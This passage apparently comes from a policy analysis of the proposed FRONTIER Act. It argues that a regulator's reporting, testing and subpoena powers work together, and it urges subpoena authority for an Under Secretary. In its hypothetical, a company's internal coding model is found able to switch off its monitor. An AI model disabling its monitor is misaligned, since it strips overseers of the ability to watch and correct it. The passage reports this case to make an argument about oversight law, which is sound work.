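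The powers work best in sequence, because a subpoena cannot obtain the result of a test that nobody has run. Suppose Northlake reports in April that it has started using a new internal model to write most of its code. In June, an evaluator finds that the model can switch off its monitor, and Northlake says its managers did not know. The regulator could then subpoena the earlier test results and the messages of the people who approved the model. The demand would be narrow and the reason for it obvious, so Northlake would struggle to call it a fishing expedition. Without the April report and the June test, the regulator would probably have had no reason to demand those records.

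The FRONTIER Act would provide the reports and, for the largest companies, the tests. Adding section 5(n) to the list of penalties would fix the apparent mistake, but officials would still see only what the verifier had collected. If Congress wants officials to be able to check the verifier's work, it should also let the Under Secretary subpoena developers, their staff and their contractors. The Under Secretary should be able to ask a court to enforce those subpoenas without waiting for the Attorney General.
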